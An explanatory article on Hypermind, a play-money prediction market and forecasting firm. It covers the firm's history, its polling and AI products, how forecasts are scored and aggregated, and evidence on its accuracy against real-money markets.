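# Hypermind: a forecasting platform that pays prizes instead of taking bets

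## What Hypermind is and where it came from

Hypermind is a forecasting company that lists its locations as New York and Paris. It runs a public prediction market, a website where people trade shares in future events and the share prices serve as probabilities. Traders use play money that they cannot buy or cash in, and the most successful traders share small cash prizes. Emile Servan-Schreiber, a cognitive scientist, and Maurice Balick founded the company in 2000 as NewsFutures, and Servan-Schreiber still heads it. The company makes its money by selling forecasts and forecasting software to organisations.

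### The market, the panel and the software

Joining the market is free, and everyone starts with the same amount of play money. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) counts 1,141 markets that reached a clear result between May 2014 and July 2026, or a little over ninety a year, with 981,180 trades in total. About 70% of the markets concerned elections and geopolitics, 21% economics and business, and 3% sport. Servan-Schreiber is the company's chief executive, but the company has put the trade-by-trade prices and winning outcomes online, so outsiders can check the count.

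The second product is a panel of forecasters for hire. A client sends in its own questions, and the panel answers them either without knowing who is asking or in a contest under the client's name. The client follows the probabilities on a dashboard or through a data feed and receives a selection of the forecasters' written reasons. Hypermind offers help with wording the questions. It also sells a daily feed of forecasts on the questions already listed in its public market, which sounds cheaper, though Hypermind gives no prices. Hypermind says that the panel has hundreds of "champion forecasters" and that they are vetted.

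Organisations with their own crowd can license Hypermind's software instead. Storm collects and ranks ideas. Prescience collects forecasts from a client's employees or members, in English or French, and can report separate crowd forecasts for different groups among them. Hypermind describes Prescience as a prediction poll in the history on its website, but as a prediction market, which is a different method, on its other corporate site. Anyone commissioning a forecast may therefore want to ask which method the forecasters will use.

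### One question, forecast two ways

One question Hypermind uses to explain Prescience is whether Smith will win the election in November. A prediction market turns this question into a share that pays 100 units if Smith wins and nothing if Smith loses. If the share trades at 70, a trader who gives Smith an 80% chance expects it to pay 80 on average, so they expect to gain 10 by buying it. A trader who gives Smith only a 60% chance would rather buy the opposite share, which costs about 30 and pays 100 if Smith loses. Buyers of the first share push its price up and buyers of the second push it down, until neither group wants to buy more. A price of 70 is therefore usually read as a 70% probability. This only approximates what the crowd believes, because a trader with a large balance can move the price further than a trader with a small one.

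*Prediction Markets Timeline* (2007), from the trade blog Midas Oracle, credits NewsFutures as the first exchange to let people trade both sides of a yes/no question by offering opposite-side shares. This design spares beginners the confusion of short-selling, which means selling shares they don't own.

In a prediction poll, each participant states a probability for Smith directly instead of trading shares, and an algorithm combines the answers. If three people say 60%, 65% and 85%, a plain average gives 70%, but working systems give some people more weight than others. After the election, each participant gets a score for accuracy. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, the psychologist Pavel Atanasov traces the idea to weather forecasters, who have to issue probabilities every day. Atanasov had tested it on political questions at the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting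 study that US intelligence agencies funded through their research arm, IARPA.

With either method, somebody must eventually decide what happened, under rules the organiser set beforehand. This decision is called resolution. If the question is whether Smith will win an election, the rules must specify whether it will be decided by the broadcasters' call, the certified count or the swearing-in, because a recount could change the apparent winner. They must also specify what happens if the vote is postponed to December. If the rules leave these points open, forecasters will interpret the question differently, and the crowd's 70% will combine answers to slightly different questions.

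If Smith loses, that alone doesn't show that 70% was a bad forecast, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. The way to judge a forecaster is by calibration, which means that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen, and likewise at every other level. ABC News' *Hedging Your Bets on Current Events* (2008) describes a real example. Early that year NewsFutures, like many other markets, put Barack Obama's chance of winning the New Hampshire primary above 80%, and Hillary Clinton won. The miss was embarrassing, but finding out whether the market was overconfident would take dozens of forecasts at around 80%.

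Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. If half of a set of yes/no questions come out "yes", a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score avoids this problem because it measures how far each forecast fell from the result. It is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A 70% forecast for Smith scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if Smith wins.

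That is the one-sided version, which counts only the error on "yes". The two-sided version adds the squared error on "no", which always doubles the score on a yes/no question. Here "no" was given a 30% chance and didn't happen, which adds another 0.09, for a total of 0.18.

| Forecast for Smith | Smith wins: one-sided (two-sided) | Smith loses: one-sided (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.50) |
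| 70% | 0.09 (0.18) | 0.49 (0.98) |
| 90% | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.81 (1.62) |

Because errors are squared, forecasters worsen their expected score by overstating their confidence. Someone who believes that Smith has a 70% chance, and says so, expects a one-sided score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person says 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

Readers who compare published scores need to know how each was calculated. In his 2026 accuracy report, Servan-Schreiber scores the same forecasts from 1,141 markets in two ways. He gets 0.322 when he adds up the errors on all the outcomes of a question and averages over every day of trading, and 0.119 when he scores each outcome separately at the midpoint of the market's life. The first method suits Hypermind's questions with three or more possible answers, and the second allows a comparison with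 platforms that list only yes/no questions.

### From NewsFutures to Hypermind

In Agenda Pública's interview *Can a citizen network predict the future of war* (2026), Servan-Schreiber says he earned a doctorate in cognitive science at Carnegie Mellon University, worked as an artificial intelligence engineer in the 1990s, and then became a science journalist. His father created the French magazine *L'Express*, and his grandfather created the business paper *Les Echos*. He got the idea for the company from an article he read while working as a journalist, which Hypermind attributes to Robin Hanson, the American economist who did much to popularise prediction markets. His version of the idea was that news sites, which get almost nothing back from the readers they inform, could collect those readers' forecasts.

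Hypermind has both American and French origins, though people sometimes describe it as French-founded. By Hypermind's own account, its two founders built the first version in Annapolis, Maryland, in the spring of 2000 and launched it first in France. Midas Oracle dates the French launch to September 2000 and the American one to April 2001. Later descriptions of the firm emphasise its American side. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) places the NewsFutures sports exchange in the United States, and a 2008 Vator profile, *Emile Servan-Schreiber*, calls NewsFutures a US company and lists its chief executive's location as Baltimore. The firm's French connections are the first launch, Servan-Schreiber's family and the present Paris address.

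NewsFutures found its American audience through *USA Today*, which hosted a version of the market from late 2001 to early 2004. In the autumn of 2003 the exchange had about 11,000 active members. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared its prices during that football season with those of TradeSports, a real-money betting exchange, and found no measurable difference in accuracy. The company has cited that result in its arguments ever since. Unlike Hypermind, where a trader who loses everything is out, NewsFutures topped up the accounts of traders who ran low. After two years, some NewsFutures players held up to 20,000 times the starting allowance.

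The drug maker Eli Lilly sponsored ten public markets on NewsFutures in April 2003 and began using its technology internally in February 2004, according to Midas Oracle. By 2008 NewsFutures' customers included Pfizer, Renault and Siemens, according to ABC News. The public exchange closed in October 2009, but the corporate work continued. In 2010 two strategy consultants, Ed Rhoads and Abe Medawar, joined the firm, and it took the name Lumenogic.

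The company's work with the Good Judgment Project led it back to running a public market. Hypermind says that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the project, invited the company in 2012 to contribute its knowledge of markets. The invitation is known only from the company's account, but a 2016 paper in *Management Science*, co-written by Tetlock and Servan-Schreiber, confirms the collaboration. The paper appears in Hypermind's reading list, *Learn more about the science of collective intelligence*. During this period the company learned the prediction-poll method, on which it later built Prescience, and adopted the idea that some people forecast well on almost any subject. In May 2014 Lumenogic opened a new play-money market called Hypermind, with the stated aim of finding and keeping such people.

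The firm itself took the name Hypermind only in 2019, so in documents from the previous five years, Hypermind refers to the market and Lumenogic to the company behind it.

The company's home page is headed *Collective intelligence tools for decision makers, since 2000*. That date is fair for the firm, but the track record it shows clients is more recent, as the accuracy figures it publishes for the Hypermind market start in 2014, when that market opened. The company had no public market of its own between then and the closing of NewsFutures in 2009.

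In 2025 the company spun out TFM Ventures to sell The Forecasting Machine, a service in which several AI models search the news and produce probabilities without human forecasters. Servan-Schreiber, who now sells both human and AI forecasts, told Agenda Pública in March 2026 that such systems had caught up with a diverse crowd of smart humans within the past year, at a far lower cost, and that he expected them to pull ahead.

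### Who pays

Hypermind's customers are companies, governments and research funders. Outsiders can confirm some names on the company's list much better than others.

The work for the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, is well attested. Hypermind reports that the OECD's foresight unit hired it in 2024 to forecast the risks and benefits of AI up to 2030, and minutes from the OECD (2024) confirm that the unit developed the exercise with Hypermind's support. The forecasts combined the answers of the human panel with those of the company's AI system, so a client today may be buying a mixture. The horizon is worth noticing too. In its own FAQ, Hypermind recommends prediction markets mainly for events less than 24 months away. (Prescience has special reward schemes for longer questions.)

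Another public client was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, which began using Prescience in 2019 to forecast disease outbreaks. Hopkins researchers and both founders documented the project in a journal article. The French electricity company EDF has been a customer since 2021. Hypermind says there have been more than fifty projects there, but it is the only source for that figure.

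Glimt is a website where volunteers forecast the course of the war in Ukraine for Ukrainian government analysts. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI launches tool for crowd forecasting* reports that the Swedish Defence Research Agency launched it in collaboration with Ukraine, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Ukraine ceasefire collaboration* also treats it as the agency's platform. Hypermind says that Glimt runs on Prescience and that more than 20,000 people take part.

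Open Philanthropy, a Californian grant-maker, funded a Hypermind contest on the progress of AI up to 2023, with prizes of about $7,000, according to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*. Hypermind and the magazine *Le Point Afrique* ran a contest on West Africa's prospects for 2022 that drew over 300 participants. Since March 2026, some European clients may have access to Hypermind's technology through the Spanish public-affairs consultancy beBartlet, which has announced an alliance with Hypermind to use it in strategic consulting.

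In all these arrangements, whoever wants the forecast provides the money, whereas on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest real-money prediction markets, the forecasters do. *Prediction Markets Are a National Security Risk*, by the American watchdog group POGO, describes contracts priced between one and 99 cents. If Smith's contract stood at 70 cents, a hundred of them would cost a user $70, before any fees, and pay either $100 or nothing. A Hypermind trader who is wrong about Smith loses play money and perhaps a share of the year's prizes, which total $5,000 across all traders, according to Servan-Schreiber (2026) in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*.

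The source of the money also affects which questions get asked. A betting platform profits from whatever people like to bet on, and Servan-Schreiber cites estimates that sport makes up 75–90% of Kalshi's volume. A Hypermind client can pay for a question that gamblers wouldn't bother with, such as how many countries a disease will reach. Relying on clients also gives the company a commercial reason to present its accuracy in the best light, and Servan-Schreiber wrote or co-wrote most of the published analysis of its market.

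## How Hypermind makes a forecast and pays for it

A client who commissions a forecast from Hypermind must choose whether the probability comes from a market, a poll or an AI system. Traders and poll participants compete for prizes, so the client is also choosing a set of incentives. Some prize rules give participants a reason to misreport their beliefs.

### Trading with play money

Suppose a share in Smith's victory costs 40 on Hypermind's public market and a trader gives Smith a 60% chance. The trader expects the share to pay 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average, a gain of 20. If the price stayed at 40, spending all 1,000 of their units would buy 25 shares, with an expected gain of 500. But by their own estimate they would have a 40% chance of losing everything. Hypermind gives no refills, so they would then be out for good. A sensible trader buys fewer shares and keeps some money for other questions.

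Traders start with equal balances and get no refills, so over many trades those who are often wrong run out of money, while those who are often right have more to spend and can move prices further. Servan-Schreiber argues that, when everyone starts equal, the only way to gain influence is to be right consistently over many predictions. This slightly overstates the case, because a trader who stakes everything on a share priced at 10 and gets lucky has ten times the starting balance after a single prediction.

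Each year, the best traders share a cash prize in proportion to their play-money profits. Servan-Schreiber puts the total prize money for the 1,141 markets in his accuracy report at 72,000 euros over 12 years, an average of 6,000 euros a year, or about 63 euros per market.

Prediction markets match trades in one of two ways. Some have an order book, where a trade happens only when a buyer and a seller agree on a price. Others use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and shifts it after each purchase. Neither the accuracy report nor the company's pages about its services specify which of these Hypermind uses. The difference matters because in an order book, a neglected question can go days without a trade and still display its old price. Servan-Schreiber uses the last price when he scores the market on days without trades.

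Traders with limited play money have little reason to correct wrong prices on long questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), a blog post, gives an example from Manifold, another play-money site. Traders there gave a wrestler who hadn't announced a candidacy a 9% chance of becoming US president, which almost anyone could see was wrong. A user who staked a full starting allowance of 1,000 units against this would have pushed the price down only to 2% and earned 35 units after two and a half years. Hypermind's traders also have limited balances, which is a good reason to follow the company's advice and use markets mainly for events less than 24 months away.

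### How the poll turns many answers into one

In a poll, participants don't have to tie up money or know how to trade. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted doctors and epidemiologists to take part in its disease project. According to *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021), the team considered both a prediction market and a poll, and chose Prescience, Hypermind's polling software, because it was easier for people without trading experience. Participants entered a probability for each possible answer, and the software made the total come to 100%.

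A market automatically gives successful forecasters more weight, because they have more to trade with. In a poll, an algorithm has to do the weighting, as Atanasov points out in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. For the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov, Rescober, Stone and colleagues (2016), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and compared their forecasts of 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll answers. But once the researchers weighted and adjusted the answers, polls in which people worked in teams beat the markets, especially in the early days of long questions. That result may not carry over fully to Prescience, because forecasters in the disease project competed as individuals, though they shared a discussion forum.

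Sell and colleagues describe the aggregation in four steps:

1. The software gives each forecaster a weight, which is higher for people who update their forecasts often and have a better record.
2. It keeps the most recent 30% of the forecasts and discards the rest.
3. It takes the weighted average of the forecasts that remain.
4. It "extremizes" the average, which means pushing it closer to 0% or 100%.

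Their description of the method gives the 30% figure but not the weights or the strength of the final push, so the example below uses invented values for both. Suppose 17 people have forecast Smith's election. Keeping the most recent 30% leaves five forecasts.

| Forecaster | Chance for Smith | Assumed weight | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 3 | 240 |
| Ben | 70% | 2 | 140 |
| Chloe | 75% | 2 | 150 |
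| David | 60% | 1 | 60 |
| Eva | 40% | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | 9 | 630 |

The plain average is 65%, but Ana has the best record, so her forecast raises the weighted average to 630 ÷ 9 = 70%. A common way to extremize is to turn the probability into odds and raise the odds to a power. Here the odds are 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33, and raising them to the power 1.5 gives 3.56. That makes the crowd forecast 3.56 ÷ 4.56, or 78%, although only one of the five people gave a probability that high.

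There are good reasons to make the average forecast more extreme. Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who ought to say 95% can err upwards by only five points but downwards by many more, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. The usual justification, according to *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, is that people know different things. If one forecaster has seen a private opinion poll and another has watched Smith's rival run out of money, and each says 70% on that evidence alone, someone who knew both facts would be more confident than either.

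The argument is much weaker if all five forecasters read the same newspaper, because they then have little separate information to combine, and extremizing may just make the crowd overconfident. The main concern in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* is that whoever extremizes a forecast is free to choose how strongly to do it. With a power of 2 instead of 1.5, the forecast for Smith would have been 84%. If Smith then lost, the one-sided Brier score would be 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the unadjusted 70%. Hypermind advertises its aggregation algorithms as customizable, so a client can reasonably ask which settings it will use and what the average was before extremizing.

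In the disease project, the extra processing made the crowd's forecasts more accurate. The plain average of everyone's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.331, the plain average of the most recent 30% scored 0.276, and the full algorithm scored 0.245. Participants never saw the full algorithm's forecast while forecasting. After entering a first forecast, they saw the plain average of the most recent 30%, so that they could compare themselves with the crowd without being given its best estimate.

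### Paying people to say what they believe

A proper scoring rule is a payment or scoring formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Take someone who gives Smith a 60% chance. One client pays €100 minus €100 times the one-sided Brier score. Another pays €1 for every percentage point the forecaster put on the actual result, which sounds just as fair. These are the payments the forecaster can expect, on average, from different answers:

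| Reported chance for Smith | Payment based on the Brier score | €1 per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | €72 | €48 |
| 60% | €76 | €52 |
| 80% | €72 | €56 |
| 100% | €60 | €60 |

A forecaster paid €1 per point does best by claiming to be certain, but under the Brier score they do best by reporting the probability they believe, whatever it is. If they believe the probability is *p* and report *r*, their expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². They can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if *r* equals *p*.

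Prescience builds on the Brier score. Every day of the disease project, it compared each person's latest forecast with the median score of the other participants on that question, adding points for beating the median and subtracting them for falling short. Since nobody's answer affects the median of the others, forecasting honestly still gives the highest expected score. People who hadn't yet answered a question received the median score, so they had a reason to join in as soon as they thought they could do better.

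In each of the first two six-month rounds, the top five forecasters won cash prizes of $100 to $599, and a performance-based raffle gave 20 others $50 each. Prizes for the top places can reward exaggeration even when the points used to rank forecasters don't. Suppose two forecasters both give Smith a 70% chance and are competing for one prize on this question alone. If both say 70%, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one says 80% instead, that person gets the prize if Smith wins, which they think is 70% likely. Exaggerating worsens their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22 but raises their chance of the prize from 50% to 70%.

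Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) analyse such contests mathematically in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Weaker forecasters gain by exaggerating because they need a lucky run, much as a losing basketball team attempts more three-pointers. A forecaster with a commanding lead gains by being overly cautious. Suppose one contestant knows which outcome of every question has a 90% chance, while the others know nothing and say roughly 50%. With 32 or more questions, the leader is more likely to win by saying 70% throughout than by staying close to 90%, because cautious answers reduce the effect of luck. Contestants may therefore not become honest even when there are many questions, although organisers often assume they will.

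Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will report roughly what they believe if both have a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's answers well. The proof covers only two people, but a contest with many strong forecasters, five prizes and a raffle may be closer to this situation than to the one with the runaway leader. The extremizing algorithm pushes the average forecast outwards to correct for a timid crowd. If forecasters are already exaggerating to win first prize, the client may get a forecast that is too extreme.

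A fixed prize pool also gives forecasters a reason to keep their arguments to themselves. Suppose they share €1,000 in proportion to their points. One forecaster has 60 points and the others have 140 between them, so the first is due €300. If that person posts a good argument on the forum and it raises the others' total to 240, their own share falls to €200. This matters to clients because they are paying for written reasons as well as probabilities. Markets are slightly better, since traders who already hold shares gain if their arguments persuade others to bid the price up, but traders still have a reason to keep quiet until they have finished buying.

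Hypermind's market prizes fall somewhere between a proper scoring rule and a contest that pays only the winner. If the prizewinning traders made a combined profit of 100,000 units in a year and share $5,000, a trader who made 2,000 units gets $100, and would get about $110 with another 200. Because the payment rises smoothly with profit, traders have little reason to gamble to overtake others, except perhaps near the rank where the prizes stop. But traders can't lose real money, so long shots are attractive to those with no profit to protect. The rule against refills discourages this, because a trader who goes broke also loses the chance of future prizes. Since the prize pool is fixed, helping a rival still reduces a trader's own prize, but only slightly when many traders share the profits.

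### Questions that nobody can score for years

Scoring rules can't be applied until the outcome is known, and a client who asks about 2050 can't make forecasters wait that long for their money. For such questions, Hypermind offers "drip" rewards, small payments at random times that are calculated using the current crowd forecast in place of the outcome. These rewards may keep people interested, but they pay for agreement with the crowd, so someone with good reason to think the crowd is wrong earns less by saying so.

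Another scheme asks people for their own forecast and for a prediction of what the others will say. Hypermind can then score everyone immediately, partly on how well they predicted the others. The same pair of answers allows a different kind of aggregation, which favours answers that turn out to be more popular than people expected. Servan-Schreiber and Balick (2021), in *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables*, adapt the formula from work by Prelec, Seung and McCoy. For a question with two answers, A and B, it comes down to this:

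*V*(A) = share choosing A × (share that A's supporters expect for B ÷ share that B's supporters expect for A)

Suppose 40% of people choose "yes" and 60% choose "no". The "yes" group expects 70% of people to say "no", while the "no" group expects only 20% to say "yes". Then *V*(yes) = 0.40 × 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 1.4 and *V*(no) = 0.60 × 0.20 ÷ 0.70 = 0.17, so the minority answer wins. The idea is that people who know their view is unpopular may well have information that the majority lacks.

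Hypermind used a version of this for numerical forecasts in a contest about AI in 2030. The software divides the range of possible values into a few hundred slices and applies the formula to each. To get coherent results from small groups (59 people in their example), Servan-Schreiber and Balick had to add cut-offs, such as ignoring a forecaster in any slice where that person put less than 5% of the probability. They chose this threshold after some experimentation and call it "rather aggressive". Because the contest is about 2030, it is too early to know whether the adjustment made the forecasts better or worse.

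### The Forecasting Machine

Contests with human forecasters take time and can be expensive. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $121,124 for Hypermind to work on a single AI forecasting tournament with Metaculus, a forecasting website. AI systems cost far less per question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a 2026 test in which a system made by the company FutureSearch produced a forecast with 212 sources in five minutes for $8.

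Hypermind's counterpart is The Forecasting Machine, the AI service it spun out in 2025. In the history on its website, Hypermind says that the forecasts update automatically. On the product page, *The Forecasting Machine*, it promotes the service by arguing that there are far too few trained forecasters for everything that needs forecasting. Neither page names the models, explains how the system combines their answers or gives a figure for its accuracy. In his July 2026 column, Servan-Schreiber quotes the head of the OECD's foresight unit, a past customer, praising forecasting machines, but the praise is for their scale and speed.

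No independent test of The Forecasting Machine appears to exist. No bot by that name finished in the top ten of Metaculus's early 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, though a developer could have entered the product under another name.

Servan-Schreiber's broader claim that AI has caught up with wise human crowds is better supported. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of the best bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but by July Astral Codex Ten described the best humans and the best bots as too close to tell apart.

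None of those bots is known to be Hypermind's. Before paying for The Forecasting Machine, a client could ask for a list of forecasts it recorded before the outcomes were known, or try it alongside the human panel on a few questions that will resolve within weeks.

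## How accurate it has been on politics, geopolitics and disease

Over twelve years, the prices on Hypermind's public market have been much more accurate than guesswork. How they compare with competitors' prices is less clear. Most of the evidence comes from people at the company, and Servan-Schreiber wrote or co-wrote nine of the eleven academic publications that Hypermind lists as being with or about the firm.

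### Twelve years of market prices

In the July 2026 accuracy report, Servan-Schreiber compares the two-sided Brier scores of 1,141 markets, averaged over every day of trading, with those of a baseline forecaster who gives equal odds to every outcome still possible.

| Type of market | Number | Hypermind's Brier score | Equal odds | Skill score | Right favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes | 694 | 0.249 | 0.500 | 50.2% | 84.1% |
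| Three or more | 447 | 0.435 | 0.703 | 38.4% | 67.6% |
| All | 1,141 | 0.322 | 0.580 | 45.6% | 77.7% |

The last column gives the share of markets in which the eventual outcome was the favourite for more than half of the time the market was open. Calculating the overall skill score directly gives 44.5% (1 − 0.322 ÷ 0.580 = 0.445). The published 45.6% matches the average of the two groups' skill scores, weighted by the number of markets, and the difference is too small to matter.

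A bigger problem is that equal odds are easy to beat. This baseline changes only when an outcome is no longer possible, while Hypermind's traders can follow the news until the last day. The daily average therefore includes days when the answer was nearly obvious. Servan-Schreiber doesn't break the scores down by time remaining, and a client who needs a forecast six months ahead would want to see that breakdown.

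Servan-Schreiber also compares Hypermind with a forecaster who always says "no". About three-quarters of the two-outcome markets were yes/no questions, and 62% of those resolved "no". This forecaster would have scored 0.767, worse than equal odds, and Servan-Schreiber takes this as evidence that the questions were contested. But the forecaster does badly only because they are always certain. A 100% forecast of "no" scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, so being wrong 38% of the time gives an average score of about 0.76. Someone who gave "yes" a 38% chance every time would have scored 2 × 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.47, slightly better than equal odds. Hypermind scored 0.222 on the same questions, less than half of that, so its traders were doing much more than predicting the status quo.

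The prices were also well calibrated. Servan-Schreiber grouped the trades into price bands five percentage points wide and compared the prices in each band with how often the events happened. The average gap was 0.96 points, or 1.45 points with bands one point wide. In his Bloomberg Opinion column of the same month, he claims "99.4% accuracy" at every probability level but doesn't explain how he calculated it, so the report's figures are preferable.

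The nearly one million trades provide evidence from only 1,141 events, because all the trades in a market depend on the same result. Servan-Schreiber took one price per outcome, at the midpoint of each market's life, which gave him 3,371 prices. Only 82 of them were between 45% and 50%. Even if those 82 outcomes were independent, chance alone could shift their observed frequency by about 11 points either way. A client can be fairly confident that an 80% price on Hypermind doesn't usually mean a 60% chance. But there are too few data to show that prices are accurate within a point or two at every price level, or on a narrow topic such as African elections.

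### Polymarket and Kalshi

According to the report's title, Hypermind is as accurate as Polymarket and Kalshi, and in one of its comparisons Hypermind was more accurate than both. When Servan-Schreiber scored each outcome separately at the market's midpoint, Hypermind got 0.119, Polymarket 0.165 and Kalshi 0.199 (lower is better).

These figures come from different questions. He used Hypermind's whole history, but for the others he used only the 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets that Brier.fyi, an independent open-source project, had matched to close counterparts on other platforms. Polymarket and Kalshi both score worst on sport, which makes up 11–12% of their samples but only 3% of Hypermind's markets. Reweighting their results to Hypermind's mix of topics improves Polymarket's score to 0.155 and Kalshi's to 0.151. That correction is shaky, because economics makes up about a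 fifth of Hypermind's mix and Kalshi's economics score comes from only about 13 markets.

Scoring each outcome separately also improves the scores of a platform whose questions have many possible answers. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives two outcomes 50% each scores 0.25. The same forecaster, giving five outcomes 20% each, scores (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) ÷ 5 = 0.16. About 39% of Hypermind's markets had three or more outcomes. This may not explain much of its lead, because its two-outcome markets averaged 0.249 on the two-sided scale, or about 0.125 on the one-sided scale, which is still better than either competitor. But that average includes the last days of trading, when forecasting is easier, so it isn't directly comparable with the midpoint scores either.

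Servan-Schreiber concedes that the comparison is only suggestive, because the platforms have listed very few identical markets and operated in different years and for different lengths of time. He writes that a conclusive test would need prices recorded at the same time on identically worded questions. He concludes that Hypermind is "very likely in the same ballpark", a more modest claim than the one in his title.

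The average calibration gap at the midpoint was 1.6 points for Kalshi, 1.8 for Hypermind and 2.0 for Polymarket. Kalshi's figure depends heavily on short-term contracts that are close to coin flips, as 88% of its 347,373 markets were priced between 45% and 50%. Without those markets, its gap falls to 0.7 points. Servan-Schreiber points out that small samples produce larger gaps by chance, and that Hypermind's gap is within its margin of error while the other two are not. He is right about the statistics, but a small sample also makes miscalibration harder to detect, and Hypermind had only 3,371 prices compared with Kalshi's 347,373.

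The closest thing to a test on the same questions is in Servan-Schreiber's Bloomberg column, which compared Hypermind's daily probabilities with those of two real-money markets, PredictIt and Betfair, on the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's nomination and election in 2016, and Emmanuel Macron's election in 2017. Hypermind was the most accurate on all four, by an average of 16% over PredictIt and 17% over Betfair. However, he chose these events because they had shocked people, and shocks favour whichever market was least sure of the conventional favourite. If one market gives an outsider 25% and another gives 15%, and the outsider wins, the first gets the better Brier score, 0.56 against 0.72. The first market would have scored worse than the second in elections that the favourite won.

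### Does real money matter?

Many economists expect people to forecast better with their own money at risk. One of them, Justin Wolfers, bet Servan-Schreiber a bottle of Californian wine against a French one that real money would produce better forecasts, and they tested it together during the 2003 American football season.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared prices for 208 games on NewsFutures, a play-money exchange, and TradeSports, where people bet real money. They used the last price before noon on the day of each game. NewsFutures' favourites had an average price of 65.6 and won 66.8% of their games, while TradeSports' favourites had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9%. The average probability given to the losing team was 0.436 on NewsFutures and 0.439 on TradeSports, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting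 contest with 1,947 people, where NewsFutures finished sixth and TradeSports eighth. NewsFutures beat the average of the contestants' forecasts with about 99% confidence, so the experiment was sensitive enough to detect some differences.

But football may be an unusually easy subject for play money, because the press covers every team in detail and bookmakers publish odds, so traders have little to discover. The two exchanges' prices differed by 3.4 points on average, which suggests that traders weren't all copying the same bookmaker. Still, Servan-Schreiber and his co-authors expected real money to be best at motivating people to search for information, and football is a weak test of that.

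Later studies of other subjects had mixed results. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008) reports that Rosenbloom and Notz found no difference on team sports, but found that real-money forecasts were better for the Dow Jones share index and a small set of other events, including political ones. Gruca and colleagues also compared box-office forecasts for 19 films and found no significant difference. However, in nearly half of their real-money markets, all the traders were students using $5 or $10 that the organisers had given them.

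They also tested the theory that play-money markets improve as good forecasters accumulate wealth. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money game, did not become significantly more accurate over four years and more than 500 films. They suggest that less knowledgeable newcomers may have cancelled out the gain. Hypermind's rule against refills should help, but Servan-Schreiber's report doesn't break down Hypermind's accuracy by year.

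In his column, Servan-Schreiber argues that in a betting market "the big money that moves prices is not necessarily the smart money". He also calls play-money markets and polls immune to the manipulation and fraud that have troubled betting platforms. Manipulators and fraudsters do have less to gain from them, but "immune" is too strong for a market where anyone can open a free account.

The best reply comes from Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, who used trading records supplied by Kalshi. On the 2024 US presidential race, four real-money markets without tight limits had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Crane and Strumpf argue that large stakes let people who trade for profit outweigh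 those who trade on their political hopes. On Kalshi, people who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their positions were unrelated to the politics of their home areas.

If this explanation is right, Hypermind's forecasts may have the same weakness, because its traders have limited balances too. But the presidential race was only one event, and because Trump won, whichever market gave him the higher probability was bound to score better. Large stakes also don't help when few people trade. Kalshi's markets on 24 House districts drew less than $250,000 in total and scored worse than FiveThirtyEight's model, at 0.241 against 0.192. Crane and Strumpf didn't test a play-money market.

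Clinton and Huang (2025) found nearly the opposite about limits. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) summarises their analysis of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 elections. PredictIt did better than Kalshi, which was right 78% of the time, and Polymarket, which was right 67% of the time. The measure records only whether a market did better than chance, so a correct forecast of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

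Hypermind's play money is probably good enough for questions where the facts are public and the hard part is weighing them, as in most elections. It is riskier when someone would have to search for the answer, because the small prizes give forecasters little reason to do so.

### The intelligence agencies' tournaments

*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Good Judgment Project won the US intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament in all four years. Hypermind, then called Lumenogic, had a supporting role. The tournament's official page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, does not list Lumenogic among the five prime contractors.

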